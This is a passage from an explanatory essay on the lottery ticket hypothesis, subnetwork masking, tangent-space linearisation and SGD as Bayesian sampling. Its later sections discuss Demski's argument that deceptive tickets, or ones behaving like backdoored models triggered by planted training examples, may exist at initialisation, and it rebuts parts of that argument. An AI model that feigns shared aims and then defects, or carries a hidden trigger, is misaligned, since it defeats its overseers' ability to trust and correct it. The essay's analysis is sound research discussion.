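Malach and colleagues also studied masks that delete whole hidden units from a two-layer network. These masks are about as powerful as training only the output weights, so they can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron in the cases that Yehudai and Shamir identified. Deleting a hidden unit is the same as setting its output weight to zero. Since the network is linear in its output weights, the resulting function lies exactly in the tangent space. Deleting individual hidden weights, however, changes what the remaining units compute and generally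 gives a function outside the tangent space.

### Does masking find a function or make one?

Some readers of Wentworth's post took these results as evidence that random networks already contain circuits for recognising dogs. Wentworth thought that much of the learning happens in the pruning itself. He replied that the units in such a subnetwork don't respond to dogs while the other connections are in place, so nothing would lead SGD to strengthen those units.

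Wentworth's example was a network with several edges between every pair of nodes, whose weights halve from one edge to the next: ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Keeping the edges of ½, ⅛ and 1/16 gives a total weight of 0.6875, and the mask 1, 0, 1, 1 gives that number's digits after the point in binary. By choosing which edges to keep, we can turn the network into any circuit with the same number of nodes. Wentworth thought it wrong to say that the initial network contains anything useful. The subset-sum construction is similar to his example, but its weights are random.

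Experiments by Zhou and colleagues support their view that masking partly trains the network. If the pruned weights were merely irrelevant, leaving them at their initial values should work as well as setting them to zero, but it usually worked worse. They then set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise left it at its initial value. This did about as well as ordinary masking at low levels of pruning and better at high levels. When they instead zeroed the weights that had moved *away* from zero, accuracy was much lower. A mask from a trained network therefore moves many weights in the direction that training would have moved them.

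Wentworth's claim about SGD is too strong if it means that the signal must be zero. Suppose a unit adds up 100 independent inputs, each +1 or −1, and only one of them indicates a dog. The unit's correlation with dogs is 0.1, and masking the other 99 inputs raises it to 1. SGD can use a correlation of 0.1, but with 10,000 inputs the correlation would be only 0.01. If the answer depended on the product of two inputs, the unit's correlation with the answer would be zero, although a subnetwork with more units might still compute that product.

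In the discussion, one reader made the similar point that every connection belongs to many subcircuits, some helpful and some harmful, and that its gradient reflects the balance between them. He thought Wentworth had exaggerated how wrong the original picture was, and Wentworth found this plausible.

Another reader cited Pensia's theorem to argue that networks may be big enough to contain the relevant circuits, but wasn't sure that gradient descent could easily find them. A third asked why Wentworth required a single dog-detecting neuron, since gradient descent could easily find a useful weighted combination of several neurons. Wentworth agreed that the right test might be more general than one neuron, and suggested the tangent space. However, real training often doesn't stay close to the linear approximation that the tangent space describes.

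### How likely random parameters are to give a function

Wentworth also relied on work by Mingard and colleagues for his claim that SGD effectively chooses at random among the functions that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), compared two probabilities for a function f and a training set S:

- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, run from random starting weights until it makes no training errors, ends at f.
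- P_B(f|S) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters give f, considering only draws that fit S without error.

The second is a Bayesian posterior probability. If P(f) is the probability that random parameters give f, and P(S) is the probability that they fit all the training data, then

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and zero otherwise.

Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD by training standard networks many times and counting how often each function appeared. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a fixed test set. P_B is harder to estimate, because random parameters almost never fit a training set of realistic size. If every labelling of 1,000 two-class examples were equally likely, the chance of drawing the correct one would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹. They therefore estimated P_B with Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of infinitely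 wide random networks.

The two probabilities were strongly correlated. A tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the posterior probability, and SGD usually found these same functions. They tended to be simple and to generalise well. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD isn't the main reason why networks favour such functions, although the choice of optimiser causes smaller differences. This is evidence that the architecture already favours functions that generalise well before training starts.

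These results, which Wentworth grouped with the NTK, are evidence about sampling rather than linearity. Redrawing all the weights until the network fits the data would match P_B exactly for any network, however nonlinear, and the final weights would be far from the first draw. In addition, the Gaussian process describes the outputs of random networks, while the NTK describes their gradients.

A linear model can also fail to match P_B. Suppose a classifier has a vector of two weights, w, that initially points in a random direction, and it labels an input x by the sign of w · x. Its only training input is at an angle of 0° and has a positive label. Training adds small multiples of this input to w until the classifier labels it correctly, then stops. We want to know how the trained classifier labels test inputs at 10° and 90°.

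| Labels at 10° and 90° | Random weights that fit (%) | Weights after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| positive, positive | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| positive, negative | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| negative, negative | 5.6 | 27.8 |

The score w · x is linear in the weights, so the linear approximation has no error, yet the two distributions differ. Training stops as soon as the label is correct, which leaves too many of the final weights near the edge of the range that fits the label. If training continued until the score was large, nearly all the final weights would label the input at 10° as positive.

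P_SGD is also an average over many random initialisations. The architecture and the distribution of initial weights favour a function with a high probability, but no individual network has to compute that function before training. The probability is high only relative to other functions that fit the training data. Before we condition on the data, even the most likely of these functions is extremely improbable.

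Counting the results of training also gives little information about rare functions. If a function has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 training runs will probably not produce it. And a fixed set of ordinary test images cannot distinguish two networks that behave differently only on unusual inputs.

### Selection and construction

Wentworth thought the main idea shared by the different versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis was that training selects among existing candidates rather than gradually constructing a solution. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, is an extreme case of selection. It starts with every possible computer program, gives shorter ones more weight and discards those that contradict the data. If one of the programs is a harmful agent, it's there from the start. Biological evolution, by contrast, took a long time to build anything like an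 agent.

Calling training "selection" is uninformative if the set of candidates is large enough. For example, we could say that SGD selects from all the functions a network can represent, even if it builds each feature gradually. Solomonoff induction is a clear case of selection because every program makes predictions from the beginning, so the data can count for or against each one separately. A random network doesn't compute the outputs of its masked subnetworks separately, and it doesn't compute most of the functions in its tangent space at all.

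A method can also select at every step and still end up with something that wasn't there at the start. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization* (2021), ran edge-popup but regularly replaced a random tenth of the pruned weights with new random values. In the simplest case of their theorem, the network has to approximate a single target weight to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If each random weight can have up to R draws, it is enough to have

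2 · ⌈16 ln(2/δ) / (ε²R²)⌉

hidden units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.2 million units with one draw and only two units with 1,000 draws. (With one draw, subset sums would need far fewer than 1.2 million.) The method only ever chooses among random values, but with two units and 1,000 draws, the values it keeps will usually have come from later draws.

Evidence from real networks suggests that early training creates much of what they learn, including most of the weight signs that Gadhikar's sparse ResNet50 needed. A network can also learn a function on which its initial tangent kernel does barely better than guessing. The good functions that Gan and Isola found near pretrained weights seem to come from pretraining, since the same search almost never worked on untrained models.

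### Demski's argument about deception

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis imply that deceptive circuits exist at the beginning of training. He was concerned with models that appear to share their developers' aims until an opportune moment, and then behave differently. His argument has four steps:

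1. Let T be the training that we actually use.
2. With enough ingenuity, we could design another training procedure, T′, that makes the network behave almost identically on T's examples but harmfully on some others.
3. If training only picks out a ticket, the ticket that T′ would find is already in the network when we train with T.
4. That ticket does well on T, so T has no reason to reject it. Training with T might therefore produce a network that behaves as if we had trained it with T′.

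The second step is realistic. In a *backdoor attack*, someone adds training examples that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

Demski was arguing against plans that use training to steer a model away from deception but work only if the model isn't already deceptive. People may assume that a randomly initialised network meets this condition, and Demski questioned that assumption.

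He first devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because he found the conclusion rather silly. The mere existence of T′ didn't seem a good enough reason to expect deception from T. By the time he wrote the post, he was less sure of this. In the comments he restated the idea as the *ensemble learning hypothesis*, in which a big network is a large collection of hypotheses and learning searches them for a good one. He admitted that the argument was still a bit sloppy.

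Adam Shimi, who also worked on AI alignment, replied that a trace of deception at the start might not matter. He argued that a barely deceptive model would gain little from deception, because lying helps only when done well. SGD could therefore reduce the loss without making the model more deceptive, and might even make it less deceptive. On this view, training goes wrong only after a model has become fairly competent at deception. Demski agreed, but said that the threshold would depend on the training method, so anyone proposing such a plan would still have to address any deception present at the start.

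Another reader raised two objections. First, harmless tickets might outnumber the deceptive one and determine the network's behaviour. Demski thought this argument could work if the mathematics held up, but not for methods that assume no deception at all. Second, the ticket might not be deceptive at the start, and T′ might make it so. The reader argued that, similarly, you aren't dangerous now just because someone could perhaps brainwash you into attacking people when you hear a code word. Demski accepted that this would remove the concern and that it fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis, where a ticket still has to be trained, but he thought it fitted the tangent-space version less well.

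### Where the argument breaks down

For masked subnetworks, Pensia's theorem makes the third step true in a wide enough random network, as long as a suitably sized target network can behave as T′ would make it behave. But the random network then also contains a subnetwork for every other behaviour that a target network of that size can produce. One commenter said that, in the same sense, a rock contains many deceptive agents, since we could interpret it as a mixture of computations and pick out the ones we want. The fourth step doesn't follow, because ordinary training doesn't choose among masks, and the harmful subnetwork produces no behaviour that training could keep or reject.

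In the tangent space, the third step is also easy to satisfy. If the kernel matrix for both the training inputs and the trigger has no zero eigenvalue, some Δθ fits all the training data and gives any chosen output on the trigger. But gradient descent is biased towards some exact fits, so it may not find this one.

The earlier network a · ReLU(x − b), linearised at a = 1 and b = 0, shows the difference. Let T contain only the point (1, 0.5). As before, gradient descent on T ends at Δa = −0.25 and Δb = 0.25, where the output at x = 2 is 1.25. Now let T′ add the point (2, −1.25), which represents the harmful behaviour. The linearised network fits both points with Δa = −2.75 and Δb = −2.25. This solution was already in the tangent space at initialisation, and it fits T perfectly. But it is about ten times as far from initialisation as the solution found by training on T alone, which never reaches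 it.

So T can favour one function over another even when both have zero loss. The result may still be unsafe, because the closest fit could behave badly on inputs outside the training data. But we would have to show that it does, and the existence of T′ doesn't show this.

One reader of Wentworth's proposal was more pessimistic than Demski, arguing that if training keeps every ticket that fits the data perfectly and then picks one at random, a deceptive ticket is as likely to be picked as any other, and there may be more deceptive tickets than harmless ones. Mingard's results count against the assumption of equal chances, because some functions that fit the data are vastly more probable than others. The risk therefore depends on the total probability of the deceptive functions rather than their number.

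The two-weight classifier shows how little we can infer about that probability from T′. Only 5.6% of the random weights that fit its training data give the input at 10° a negative label. If we add that input to the training data with a negative label, the share becomes 100%, as it would even if the original share were one in a billion. For real networks, a bias towards simple functions might make a special exception for one trigger unlikely. That bias would help less if a deceptive strategy were itself a simple way to do well in training.

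Whether Demski has found a problem with a safety plan depends on what the plan assumes about the network at initialisation. A random network almost certainly meets the assumption that no deceptive circuit is active, since even a dog detector is very unlikely to arise by chance. But if the plan assumes that no deceptive function exists among the masked subnetworks or in the tangent space, most large networks probably violate that assumption before training begins, including any that would turn out to be harmless.
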